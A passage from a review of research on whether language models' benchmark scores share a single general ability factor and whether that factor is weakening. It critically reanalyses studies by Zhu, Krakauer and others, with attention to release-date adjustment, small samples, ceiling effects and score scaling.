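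Among these 96 configurations, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis supported keeping only one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, well above the threshold of 1.79 from random data, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57.

| Study | Models or configurations | Tests | Average correlation | Share of total variance |
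|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić, Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84 | 85.4% (factor) |
| Ilić, GLUE | 88 | 10 | 0.84 | 85% (factor) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 65.6% (factor) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | – | 75% (factor) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 (rank) | 79.4% (component) |

Zhu's percentage is a first-component share, so it is not directly comparable with the factor percentages in the last column. It can be fairly compared with Ilić and Gignac's results because both studies used twelve tests. Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 implies a first-component share of at least 75%, compared with Zhu's 79.4%. This shows no sign of a decline, even though Zhu's sample has far stronger models and harder benchmarks. However, differences in the benchmarks or in the spread of models could be hiding a decline.

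### Removing the effect of release date

In Zhu's sample, release date explained about half the variance in scores on the leading factor. To see how much of the factor came from pooling models of different dates, Zhu repeated the analysis after date adjustment, which had three steps:

1. For each benchmark, fit a straight line that predicts the score from the release date.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the real one, which leaves how far each model is above or below what its date would suggest.
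3. Standardise these differences and run the factor analysis again.

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, and each correlates at 0.60 with release date. Adjusting for release date lowers the correlation between them to (0.79 − 0.60²) / (1 − 0.60²), or 0.67. If every pair of the twelve benchmarks had these correlations, the first-component share would drop from 81% to 70%. A general factor can therefore be closely related to release date and still be strong after adjusting for it.

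Zhu measured how much adjusting for date changed the first factor's share of the common variance. Parallel analysis had kept only one factor, whose share would always be 100%, so Zhu extracted three. The first factor's share was 74.5% before the adjustment and 59.6% after it. The drop of 14.9 percentage points was just under the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial effect of date.

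The uncertainty in the size of the drop matters more than that near miss. Zhu recalculated the drop on many random resamples of the 96 configurations, and the 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so removing the date trend might leave the first factor's share unchanged or cut it by nearly half. After the adjustment, parallel analysis still kept a single factor.

The 74.5% share depends heavily on analysis choices. Keeping only one row per model removed just seven of the 96 configurations but raised the share to 90.2% and increased the drop after date adjustment to 24.1 points. Rank correlations gave a share of 94.5%, and rescaling the percentage scores to spread out the extremes gave 91.8%.

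The eigenvalues also suggest that 74.5% is too low. If each benchmark counts as one unit of variance, the three factors together account for 10.45 units. The second principal component accounts for 0.91 units and the third can't account for more, so the shared variance outside the main dimension should be at most about 1.8 units. That leaves roughly 8.6 of the 10.45 units, or 83%, for a general factor chosen to explain as much variance as possible. Zhu's extraction method uses a different criterion and assigned 2.34 units to the second factor.

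Date adjustment also removes real progress. Newer models have better training data and methods, and if those improve many abilities at once, the shared improvement is part of what a general factor should capture. The adjusted share is therefore useful for someone choosing between models released at about the same time, but it is not a corrected estimate of how general AI progress has been.

### How much one number leaves out

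A dominant factor can still leave out useful information, so Zhu hid one of the four work-related benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One set of predictions used only a model's average on those eleven, and another used its scores on three factors. Zhu trained each prediction formula on four-fifths of the configurations and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every configuration had been in the test group. Zhu also re-estimated the factors each time to keep information from the test group out of the training.

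The plain average alone explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores. The three factors explained 80.8%, which removes about a sixth of the error that the average left. Squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a standardised scale where always guessing the mean gives an error of about 1. The reduction was nearly the same with one row per model. The factors also predicted seven of the other eight benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information was not specific to work-related tasks.

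These results come from ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights. Another linear method gave almost the same improvement, but using three factors increased the squared error in two methods based on decision trees, by 0.23 with a random forest and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. Tree methods often need more than 96 rows of data, and here they were less accurate than ridge regression even when predicting from the plain average. The linear results are therefore more believable, but they need confirmation in a larger sample.

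It is also unclear what the three factors measure. After date adjustment, one was mainly about work-like tasks, another about academic knowledge, and the third about hard physics and reasoning, and they correlated with one another at up to 0.72. Zhu also hid only one benchmark at a time, so the predictions could draw on very similar ones. For example, two of the twelve benchmarks are versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line.

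*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* provides similar evidence from a larger set of tasks. It tested 65 models from 26 organisations on 163 tasks and built a system to predict models' scores. For models new to the system, it predicted scores on 112 tasks from each model's answers to just 16 questions from other tasks, with an average error below 7 percentage points. Such accuracy from so few questions would be hard to explain if abilities were mostly separate. However, the system combined one general ability with several narrower ones, and it predicted better than a version with a single ability. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and include many of the strongest recent models.

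*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces Epoch AI's single number with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-number index predicted left-out scores much better than a one-number index. But the data included groups of people as well as models, and some puzzles that are easy for people are hard for models, so a single scale was bound to fit poorly. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The paper is therefore weak evidence that it takes four numbers to describe models alone.

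These tests qualify the claim that one dimension dominates. A general score predicts most of the differences between models on a new benchmark, but adding a few narrower scores improves the prediction a little.

### Whole samples and the strongest models

None of these studies compares the correlations among the strongest models with those among weaker ones. A high correlation in a whole sample can come entirely from the difference in average scores between the two groups. Suppose half the models are weak and half are strong, and two benchmarks are uncorrelated within each half. If the averages of the two halves are three within-half standard deviations apart on both benchmarks, the correlation in the whole sample is still 0.69.

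Zhu's data contain such a gap. A clustering algorithm divided 409 configurations into 302 weaker ones, with a median release date of September 2025, and 107 stronger ones, with a median of March 2026. The stronger group averaged 37.1 on the leaderboard's overall index, and the weaker group averaged 13.7. Adjusting for release date does not fully remove this gap, because strong and weak models also come out in the same month. Calculating the correlations separately within each group would come closer to testing ability differentiation, although the narrower range of ability in each group would lower the correlations in both.

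Some evidence already suggests that correlations across a whole sample can hide differences among current models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* lists METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as tests on which current models differ even though correlations over the full range of dates are high. Krakauer, who argues that the general factor has weakened, pooled models from different years and still found that all the benchmarks correlated positively and that only one component was worth keeping.

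## The case that the general factor is weakening

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* makes the most direct argument that the general factor has weakened. It analyzes models both together and grouped by release date. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025, mostly from the developers' own reports. Only 246 of the 546 possible scores are available, because the oldest models predate many of the benchmarks and developers often stop reporting older benchmarks for new models.

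Krakauer therefore worked mainly with two small sets of benchmarks. The first consists of MMLU, GSM8K (school-level arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), and 22 models have scores on all four. The second adds GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which reduces the sample to 19 models.

### A rise and a fall across four periods

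Krakauer split the timeline into periods according to how developers were improving their models, and ran a separate principal component analysis for each. These are the results for the four-benchmark set:

| Release dates | Main development | Models | Average correlation | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | Early growth in model size | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
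| March 2023 – March 2024 | Very large general-purpose models | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | More competing companies, new designs | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | Models that reason at length before answering | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

With GPQA Diamond included, the first-component share fell from 92% among the seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among the seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer relies most on this drop, arguing that models in the same period came out only months apart, so their shared improvement over time can hardly affect the result.

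That is more convincing for the later group, which covers six months, than for the earlier one, which covers 13. Krakauer estimates that MATH scores rose by about 34 percentage points a year. At that rate, they would rise by 37 points in 13 months and 17 in six. Newer models therefore have more room to beat older ones on every benchmark in the longer period, which raises the correlations. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups, so saturation may have lowered the correlations in the later one.

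The periods also group models by date rather than ability. Llama 2 70B Chat, which has the lowest general score in the sample, is in the same period as GPT-4, which scores 58 on Krakauer's scale from 0 to 100. A test of ability differentiation would compare strong and weak models within a period, but even the largest period has only eight models.

### Whether chance could explain the fall

A standard test devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher shows how much confidence such small groups allow. It asks how often two samples would produce correlations at least this far apart if the true correlations were equal. Correlations near 1 vary less from sample to sample than those near 0, so the test first puts them on a scale where the uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of cases:

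z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale, the standard error of one correlation is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. Treating the average correlations of 0.90 and 0.43 as if each were a single correlation, the test has three steps:

1. Convert the correlations. An r of 0.90 becomes 1.47 and an r of 0.43 becomes 0.46, a difference of 1.01.
2. Calculate the standard error of the difference from the eight and four models. It is √(1/5 + 1/1), or 1.10.
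3. Divide the difference by its standard error, which gives 0.92.

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 36% of the time (p ≈ 0.36), far above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The same test gives p-values above 0.4 for the drop between the two middle periods, whether it uses four or five benchmarks.

This calculation is rough. Each average combines six correlations, which removes some noise, so the test may overstate the uncertainty. But several models come from the same companies and are not independent, which makes the test understate it. The main problem is that one group has only four models. For a single correlation of 0.43 from four models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.91 to 0.98, so the data would be compatible with almost any change in the general factor, including an increase.

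First-component shares are also inflated in groups this small, because four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions. If scores on four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would still capture about 60% of the variance on average among four models, and about 72% among three. Krakauer's 64% and 79% are not far above those levels.

In Krakauer's parallel analysis of seven models and four benchmarks, the first component of randomly shuffled scores explained more than 64% of the variance in 5% of cases. A share of 64% would therefore be borderline evidence for any general factor, even among seven models.

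Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis cannot be applied to the four most recent models and calls their results suggestive. For the two middle periods, parallel analysis supports keeping exactly one component. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 had an average rank correlation of 0.79, which gives no sign that the fall continued, although the sample pools weak and strong models.

### Adding models one at a time

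The fall nearly disappears when Krakauer adds models in order of release and recalculates the components each time. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance peaks at 95.5% in early 2024, around the release of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and ends at 93.3%, never dropping below 90%. The second component's share grows only from 3.1% to 3.9%.

Krakauer explains that the older models hide the recent decline, which is plausible because pooling weak and strong models keeps the correlations high. The cumulative results are therefore weak evidence against a decline among recent models. But the case for a substantial fall then depends on the results for separate periods, which cover very small groups of models.

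A further test checked for a shift in the level of the cumulative share. It sums each successive value's deviation from the average, so a long run of values on one side produces a large total. The test detected a shift in early 2024 (p = 0.004). Krakauer warns against taking this result at face value because consecutive samples differ by only one model and the test cannot distinguish a gradual trend from a sudden change. The share also fell by only about two points from its peak.

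### Two results that do not add up

Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for models released from September 2024 and treats it as a sign of a possible second factor. But the eigenvalues for four benchmarks must add up to 4, and the first is 64% of that, or 2.56, so the first two would total 4.44, which is too high.

The likely cause is that the analysis divided by the number of models, N, when standardising the scores but by N − 1 when computing the correlations, which makes every eigenvalue too large by a factor of N/(N − 1). Correcting for this lowers 1.88 to 1.41, and lowers the second eigenvalue for 2019–2023 from 1.24 to 0.83. The paper's appendix supports this explanation. For the two middle periods, the same correction turns the main table's second eigenvalues of 0.28 and 0.49 into the 0.24 and 0.42 listed in the appendix.

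The old rule of keeping components with eigenvalues above 1 would then indicate a second factor only in the latest period. That period's second eigenvalue, 1.41, is unremarkable, because with four models at most three eigenvalues can be above zero, and those three average at least 1.33 whatever the scores are. The correction does not affect the first-component shares, because it changes all the eigenvalues by the same proportion.

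The other inconsistency concerns effective dimensionality, which summarises how many components matter. Krakauer calculates it by squaring each component's share of the variance, adding up the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. The result is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance and 5 if five components are equally large. Krakauer reports that effective dimensionality rose from 1.3 to 1.9 on the five-benchmark set as reasoning models arrived.

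The value of 1.9 doesn't fit the component shares. In the final sample, the first three components have shares of 90%, 7% and 2%, which gives 1/(0.90² + 0.07² + 0.02²), or about 1.2. A value of 1.9 would require a first-component share of 61% to 71%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 1.23 for the same 19 models. The higher figure may be left over from an earlier version of the data with fewer GPQA scores. It should not count as evidence of new dimensions.

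### What remains after date adjustment

Krakauer also adjusted the scores for release date, which explained 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores, the lowest and highest figures among the benchmarks. The adjustment lowered the share of variance explained by the first component from 90% to 77% on five benchmarks, and from 93% to 81% on four. All the correlations remained positive, and parallel analysis still supported one component.

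The adjusted share of 77% equals the share for April to September 2024 alone. Krakauer concludes that the general factor in the field as a whole has already fallen to that level. But the adjusted figure covers all 19 models, including those from the period when the share was 92%, so it is not an estimate for recent models. The match could equally mean that shared improvement over 13 months inflated the 92% and that the general factor hardly changed.

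Adjusting for release date therefore shows how much of the pooled correlation is associated with release date, not whether the general factor has weakened. Krakauer compares the 77% with the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found in 591 models, but the 77% is the share of the variance explained by a component on five benchmarks, while the 66% is the share explained by a factor on twelve. The average correlations are a fairer comparison, and they are almost identical, at 0.71 in Krakauer's adjusted data and 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's.

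### Reasoning and execution

Krakauer next looked for specialisation beneath the general factor by subtracting the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlating the residuals. The residuals formed two clusters, which Krakauer calls reasoning and execution. In the reasoning cluster, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59. In the execution cluster, GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.53. Correlations between the clusters were strongly negative, including −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. MMLU belonged to neither cluster.

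Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, and that the general factor hides the trade-off. But subtracting a principal component itself makes most of the remaining correlations negative. The component is a weighted sum of the scores, so once it is removed, the same weighted sum of what remains is zero for every model. A model that is above zero on one benchmark therefore has to be below zero on another.

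If all the benchmarks have equal weights and equal remaining variance, the average correlation must be −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of benchmarks. For five benchmarks, that is −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. The same problem arises when psychologists divide people by total score.

It also weakens a second argument. On four benchmarks, four of the six remaining correlations were negative both in March 2023–March 2024 and in April–September 2024, and Krakauer treats this persistence as evidence of real trade-offs inside the models. But with equal weights, the correlations would average −0.33 in both periods, so many pairs would stay negative even if the models had no trade-offs.

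The clusters are more believable because they also appear in the date-adjusted scores, from which Krakauer had not subtracted a component. In those scores, GSM8K correlated with HumanEval at 0.90, and MATH with GPQA Diamond at 0.86. The lowest correlation, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, was still 0.47, so models that were good at school arithmetic for their date also tended to be good at graduate-level science. The specialisation therefore involved no trade-off, and it was small, since the second component captured only 7% of the variance before date adjustment.

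Krakauer also found that, within the reasoning cluster, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in March 2023–March 2024 to 0.13 in April–September 2024, after subtracting each period's own first component. This could mean that companies had begun to specialise within reasoning. But the result compares seven models with seven others, and most of the ten benchmark pairs changed much less.

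### Reasoning models and tools as an explanation

Krakauer's explanation is that companies once improved their models in much the same way, by training larger ones on more text. Whichever company had scaled up the most did better at nearly everything, so one number described most of the differences between models. Companies then began to use different methods. Some chose designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, some trained specifically for programming, and some built reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Models also gained tools such as web search and code execution.

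Correlations could plausibly weaken if one company improves programming and another improves mathematics, because each improvement adds variance that the general factor doesn't explain. But the average correlation on four benchmarks had already fallen from 0.90 to 0.73 among models from April to September 2024, before the group that includes o1-preview and R1. Reasoning models can therefore account only for the later drop to 0.43, which is based on four models.

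The evidence on tools is weaker. Krakauer argues that tools took over routine work such as calculation, and that the general factor then shifted from carrying out procedures towards knowledge. The data do not record which models used tools, and Krakauer notes that the benchmarks were designed for models without tools.

The main evidence for the shift is a change in the benchmarks' weights in the first component. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark sample rotated the weights by 6.4 degrees, more than adding any other model did. Yet V3 is a general-purpose model, not a reasoning model like R1. The rotation was also small, with a cosine similarity of 0.994 between the old and new weights, where 1 means identical direction. When Krakauer removed V3 from the full sample, the weights rotated by 5.6 degrees, so this result depends heavily on a single model.

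Krakauer also cites a fall in HumanEval's weight from about 0.5 to 0.20. But the 0.20 comes from a different set of six benchmarks, with only nine models. On the original four benchmarks, HumanEval's weight rose to 0.54 in April–September 2024. A benchmark's weight can change because the other benchmarks in the set changed, so these numbers do not show that programming became less related to general ability.

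### Studies that find several factors

Other researchers have found several factors in benchmark scores, which might seem to support Krakauer. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests. They identified three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance:

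- Comprehension, which included answering questions about a passage and summarising news articles.
- Language modelling, meaning the prediction of the next word or word fragment in a text.
- Reasoning, which included mathematics and finding patterns in symbols.

Some of this structure came from differences in training. Models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). The lower language modelling scores make sense, because such training moves a model away from simply predicting text. One small instruction-trained model was four standard deviations below average in language modelling, enough to have a large influence in a sample of 29.

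The three factors were correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. A single, more general factor would reproduce these correlations, with loadings of about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. The three factors can therefore coexist with a more general one, as narrower factors do in the standard accounts of human intelligence.

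Burnell and colleagues are cautious about their results because the sample was small and the three-factor model fitted poorly. Their data come from models released between May 2020 and January 2023, before any of the models in which Krakauer sees a decline, so abilities had already separated into several factors before the supposed weakening. Their average correlation was 0.56, compared with Krakauer's 0.73 for mid-2024, but the two studies' tasks differed too much for this to show whether the general factor had strengthened.

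*From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge, and social and ethical judgment. The structure was fairly stable, since all eight factors reappeared when the researchers left out 30% of the models at random. But some factors were much narrower than others. The strongest loading on the social and ethical factor was 0.38, so that factor explained at most 14% of the variance in any one task.

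### How the rule determines the count

The number of factors depends heavily on the rule for choosing it. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which stops adding factors when another would not improve the fit to the data enough to justify the added complexity. This gave three factors, as did a separate Bayesian analysis, although a plot of the eigenvalues was compatible with four.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* combined the eigenvalue-above-1 rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Each criterion can produce many factors. Even a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns would have about 18 eigenvalues above 1. Real scores produce fewer when a few strong dimensions account for most of the variance.

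A fixed variance threshold can be even more misleading. Suppose every pair of 44 tests correlates at 0.73, so that a single factor accounts for every correlation. The first principal component captures 74% of the variance, and each of the others captures 0.6%. The eigenvalue rule keeps one component, but a threshold of 85% keeps 20. The extra 19 contain only variance unique to individual tests.

The researchers also tried six, seven, nine and ten factors. Using fewer than eight merged some of the skills, while using more left the original eight largely intact and added redundant ones. This is a reason to consider eight a useful level of detail, but the paper does not present it as the one correct number.

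Whether a general factor appears can also depend on how an analyst presents the results, because many different sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well once the number of factors is fixed. *From Benchmarks to Skills* used varimax, a method that looks for uncorrelated factors that each have a few high loadings and many low ones. Such factors are easier to name as skills, but varimax spreads whatever all the tasks share across the eight factors, so it would not report a separate general factor even if one dominated the scores.

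*AI Cartography* instead specified six possible structures in advance. It analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks, with data up to March 2025. Because there were too many questions to fit at once, the researchers repeatedly drew smaller sets and combined the results.

They preferred a structure with one general factor that affects every question and six others, one for each benchmark. It distinguished right from wrong answers better than a single general factor did, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the general factor dominated, and it rose consistently with model size. Most of the benchmark-specific factors had little relation to size. The one for IFEval, a test of following instructions, depended mainly on how developers had tuned a model after its initial training.

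So although the analysis here counts seven factors, the general factor is strong. Its strength may even be overstated, because this kind of structure tends to exaggerate the general factor in human data. Nobody has established whether it does so for language models. The benchmark-specific factors are also uncertain. Some of the more flexible structures still fitted well after the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, which suggests that part of their advantage comes from flexibility alone.

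### Several factors and change over time

None of these counts shows that the general factor has weakened. Showing that would require comparing its strength in two groups of models, using the same tasks and method. The number of factors could stay the same while the general factor weakened, or increase while the general factor stayed just as strong, as happened with the specialised skills of the schoolchildren Bardach and colleagues studied.

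*From Benchmarks to Skills* includes one test across time. The researchers estimated the eight factors from 48 older models, then used them to describe 12 newer ones. The factors described the newer models less accurately, with an average squared error (on a normalised scale) of 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the older models. A weakening of the relations between abilities would produce this result.

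The researchers, however, interpreted the result as movement within the existing structure rather than new dimensions appearing. They found the largest errors among models from the same family, including Cohere's Command A and Command R, which suggests peculiarities in certain developers' training more than a general change. The test also measured the fit of all eight factors together, so its errors could have grown because the narrower skills had changed, even if the general factor was as strong in the newer models as in the older ones.

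## The case that the data cannot yet tell

The correlation between models' scores on different tests depends partly on how much the models differ from one another, how hard the tests are, how the scores are scaled and how many of the models are near-copies. Each of these can produce a decline that looks like ability differentiation, or hide real differentiation. A lower correlation among strong models than among weak ones therefore would not prove that the strong models' abilities are less closely related, even if researchers used the same tests and method for both groups.

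### A narrower range of ability

Suppose two benchmarks each have a loading of 0.9 on the general factor. The factor explains 0.81 of each benchmark's variance, the residual variance is 0.19, and the benchmarks correlate at 0.81. Now take a group of models whose general ability is only half as spread out, but in which extra ability still raises both scores by as much as before:

1. The variance of general ability falls to a quarter, because variance is the square of the standard deviation.
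2. The variance that the factor contributes to each benchmark falls from 0.81 to 0.2025.
3. The residual variance is still 0.19, so each benchmark's total variance is 0.3925.
4. The correlation is 0.2025 / 0.3925, or 0.52.

If ability is normally distributed, it is 49% as spread out within the top quarter as in the whole population. A researcher who compared the best quarter of models with the full set would therefore see the correlation drop by about 0.3 even if ability differentiation did not exist.

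Psychologists can compare matching ends of a normal curve, where range restriction affects both groups equally, but language models may not be distributed like that. A leaderboard could contain hundreds of small models of very uneven quality and a few dozen leading models with similar scores. The leading models would then show lower correlations just because their scores vary less.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing raw loadings and residual variances instead of correlations. A raw loading is how many points a score rises for each unit of general ability, with both groups measured on the same scale. In the example, the raw loading stays at 0.9 and the residual variance at 0.19, so the researcher would correctly conclude that nothing had changed. Standardising the scores separately within each group would make the loading appear to fall from 0.9 to 0.72.

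A researcher can also reverse the calculation. When two tests have equal loadings and equal residual variances, r / (1 − r) is proportional to the variance of general ability. This quantity is about 4.3 for the full group and 1.1 for the narrower one, whose variance is a quarter as large. Multiplying 1.1 by four and converting back to a correlation recovers the original 0.81. This requires knowing how much general ability varies in each group, and a test that is too easy for the strong models will understate how much they differ.

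### Ceilings and floors

Fogarty and Stankov compare easy intelligence tests to a weightlifting competition with only moderate weights. All the strong lifters succeed, so the results don't show which of them is strongest. Very heavy weights have the same problem with weak lifters, who all fail. Ceiling effects therefore lower correlations among the most able people, which looks like ability differentiation. Floor effects lower correlations among the least able, which looks like the reverse.

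The effect on benchmark scores can be large. Suppose two benchmarks each have 200 equally hard questions, about as many as GPQA Diamond, and models' true success rates on them correlate at 0.9 at every level of ability. Among mid-level models, the true rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Luck on individual questions adds noise of about 3.5 points, which lowers the observed correlation to 0.80. Among strong models, the true rates average 96%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The noise is 1.4 points, larger than the real differences, and it lowers the observed correlation to 0.31.

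Fogarty and Stankov checked whether easy tests explained Spearman's law by giving harder ones to 25 boys of high ability and 20 of low ability at an Australian school. The boys were about 15, and their results on an earlier aptitude test corresponded to IQs above 112 for the high group and below 88 for the low group. In the hardest tasks, the boys did two tests at once, working out how three tones had been reordered while spotting which letter had changed in a set.

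Combined scores on two of these double tasks correlated at 0.44 in the high group and −0.02 in the low group. With the aptitude score added as a third measure, the first component explained 67% of the variance in the high group and 37% in the low group, compared with the 33% that three unrelated measures would give. The measures therefore shared more variance among the more able boys, the opposite of what Spearman's law predicts.

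The groups were too small to make this convincing. Fogarty and Stankov report that the difference between the two correlations was significant in a one-sided test, but Fisher's formula gives a two-sided p-value of 0.13. Their comparison of the full correlation tables gave a p-value of 0.16. A floor effect doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the tests measured the low group about as reliably as the high group. Boys in the low group differed consistently from one another within each task, but those who did well on one task were no more likely to do well on another.

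Their second study used four speed tests, with tasks such as checking whether two numbers were identical. Nearly everyone finds these tasks easy, but people of all abilities differ in how fast they do them. From 179 people, mostly psychology students, the researchers selected 28 with high scores and 29 with low scores on a separate set of about 20 tests. The first component of the speed tests explained 60% of the variance in the high group and 58% in the low group. This fits the view that correlations stay the same across ability levels when a test suits everyone. However, the study could reliably have detected only a very large difference, such as one between correlations of 0.50 and 0.87.

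Fogarty and Stankov also quote Detterman and Daniel's correlations before adjustment for measurement error. On the children's Wechsler scale, the average correlation was 0.42 in the lowest of five ability groups, 0.29 in the next and 0.22 in the highest. On the adult scale, the averages were 0.56, 0.37 and 0.26. On both scales, about two-thirds of the decline came between the lowest group and the next, which supports Fogarty and Stankov's objection that the law depends heavily on people with very low scores.

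### How many benchmarks have reached a ceiling

Ceilings are a common problem in AI benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the top models. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance might produce. The index runs from 0 to 1, and values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation.

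The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends on a generous allowance for chance differences between models' scores. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the index uses the square root of the number of questions, so it treats a benchmark with 400 questions as if it had 20. If the best model scores 90% on this benchmark and the fifth-best scores 85%, the index is 0.79. Using all 400 questions would lower it to 0.01. Switching to the full number of questions hardly changes the ranking of the benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92), but it moves 82% of them to a different category out of five.

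The index can also be high when the top five models all score poorly, and it excludes every model below fifth place. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated is therefore a reason for caution when comparing the very top models, but it does not estimate how many benchmarks would distort the correlations among 100 strong models.

Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of benchmarks released within the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had private questions.

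Data on individual questions show the same problem. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 12 models to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, and placed the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties on a common scale. Few questions had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had an ability above 3.0. In the simplest version of the paper's statistical model, which ignores guessing, an AI model with an ability of 3.0 would have an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1.0.

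Combining many benchmarks can partly compensate for saturation. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated a general capability score for hundreds of models and predicted that the estimates would be least precise for the strongest. But the typical standard error fell from 0.187 in the lowest fifth of models to 0.084 in the highest, because developers and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks. General ability may therefore be well measured at the top even if many individual benchmarks are saturated there. This helps researchers group models by ability, but measuring correlations between benchmarks within a group still requires each benchmark to distinguish between the models in it.

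The obvious remedy is to use harder questions. Another is to use questions that distinguish among weak models about as well as among strong ones. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) tried the second approach, using the results of 134 AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It measured effective dimensionality, the summary of component sizes that Krakauer also used, which is lower when fewer components dominate. This measure fell as the agents improved, which suggested that one dimension was becoming more dominant. But the trend disappeared on the 70 problems whose variance had changed by less than 20% between earlier and later agents, so at least part of the original decline was probably a ceiling effect.

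Ceilings can distort the results in either direction. In the calculation with two 200-question benchmarks, a ceiling weakened the correlation between total scores, but in Sha and Zhao's analysis of individual problems, it seemed to make one dimension more dominant.

Another approach is to estimate models' abilities from the demands of each question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) did this for 18 kinds of demand and reports that the resulting scales still separated large models after their percentage scores had levelled off. It also notes that wrongly labelled questions may keep scores from reaching 100%, so models can reach the ceiling at a lower score. But no scoring method can recover differences between models from questions they all answer correctly.

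### How the scores are scaled

Equal gains in capability can produce unequal gains in percentage scores. In the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same gain that takes one model from 50% to 73% on a benchmark would take another from 95% to 98%. Two analysts with the same test answers could therefore reach different conclusions about how strongly the best models' scores correlate, if one used percentages and the other used a scale that spreads out the extremes.

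Small differences in the shape of a score distribution can make correlations appear to weaken as ability rises. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, simulated test scores and analysed them with the older methods, which compare groups. The results looked like ability differentiation when the scores had a longer tail at the high end, and like the reverse when the longer tail was at the low end. The skew was well within the range researchers usually ignore, and the pattern broadly reappeared in real scores from a study of twins raised apart.

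Newer methods avoided only part of this problem. When Murray and colleagues applied them to the same simulated data, the loadings did not change with ability, but the residual variances did. A long upper tail stretches out the differences between high scorers, including differences unrelated to general ability. Rising residual variance alone is therefore not sufficient evidence of differentiation, because the scale could have produced it.

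Korneev and colleagues used three artificial data sets to test moderated factor analysis, the most flexible of the three methods used on people. They designed the sets to have similar correlations between four tests. One set contained real differentiation, with loadings that fell and residual variances that rose as general ability increased. The other two contained no differentiation, but one imitated tests with more easy questions than hard ones, and the other imitated a sample missing the most able people.

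The sample without its most able members produced the most misleading result, a false effect larger than the real one. After the researchers rescaled its scores to fit a normal curve, the estimated loadings fell by 0.08 to 0.10 for each unit of general ability, and the residual variances rose by 0.09 to 0.11. In the data with real differentiation, the loadings fell by 0.05 to 0.06 and the residual variances rose by 0.07 to 0.08.

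Researchers often rescale scores to a normal curve to guard against skew, as Arden and Plomin did in their study of twins. This makes sense if the test causes the skew, but if the skew comes from who is in the sample, rescaling can create the appearance of differentiation. This is a serious problem for studies of language models, because nobody knows what a representative sample of models would look like. For instance, a leaderboard that covers only freely available models may leave out many of the strongest.

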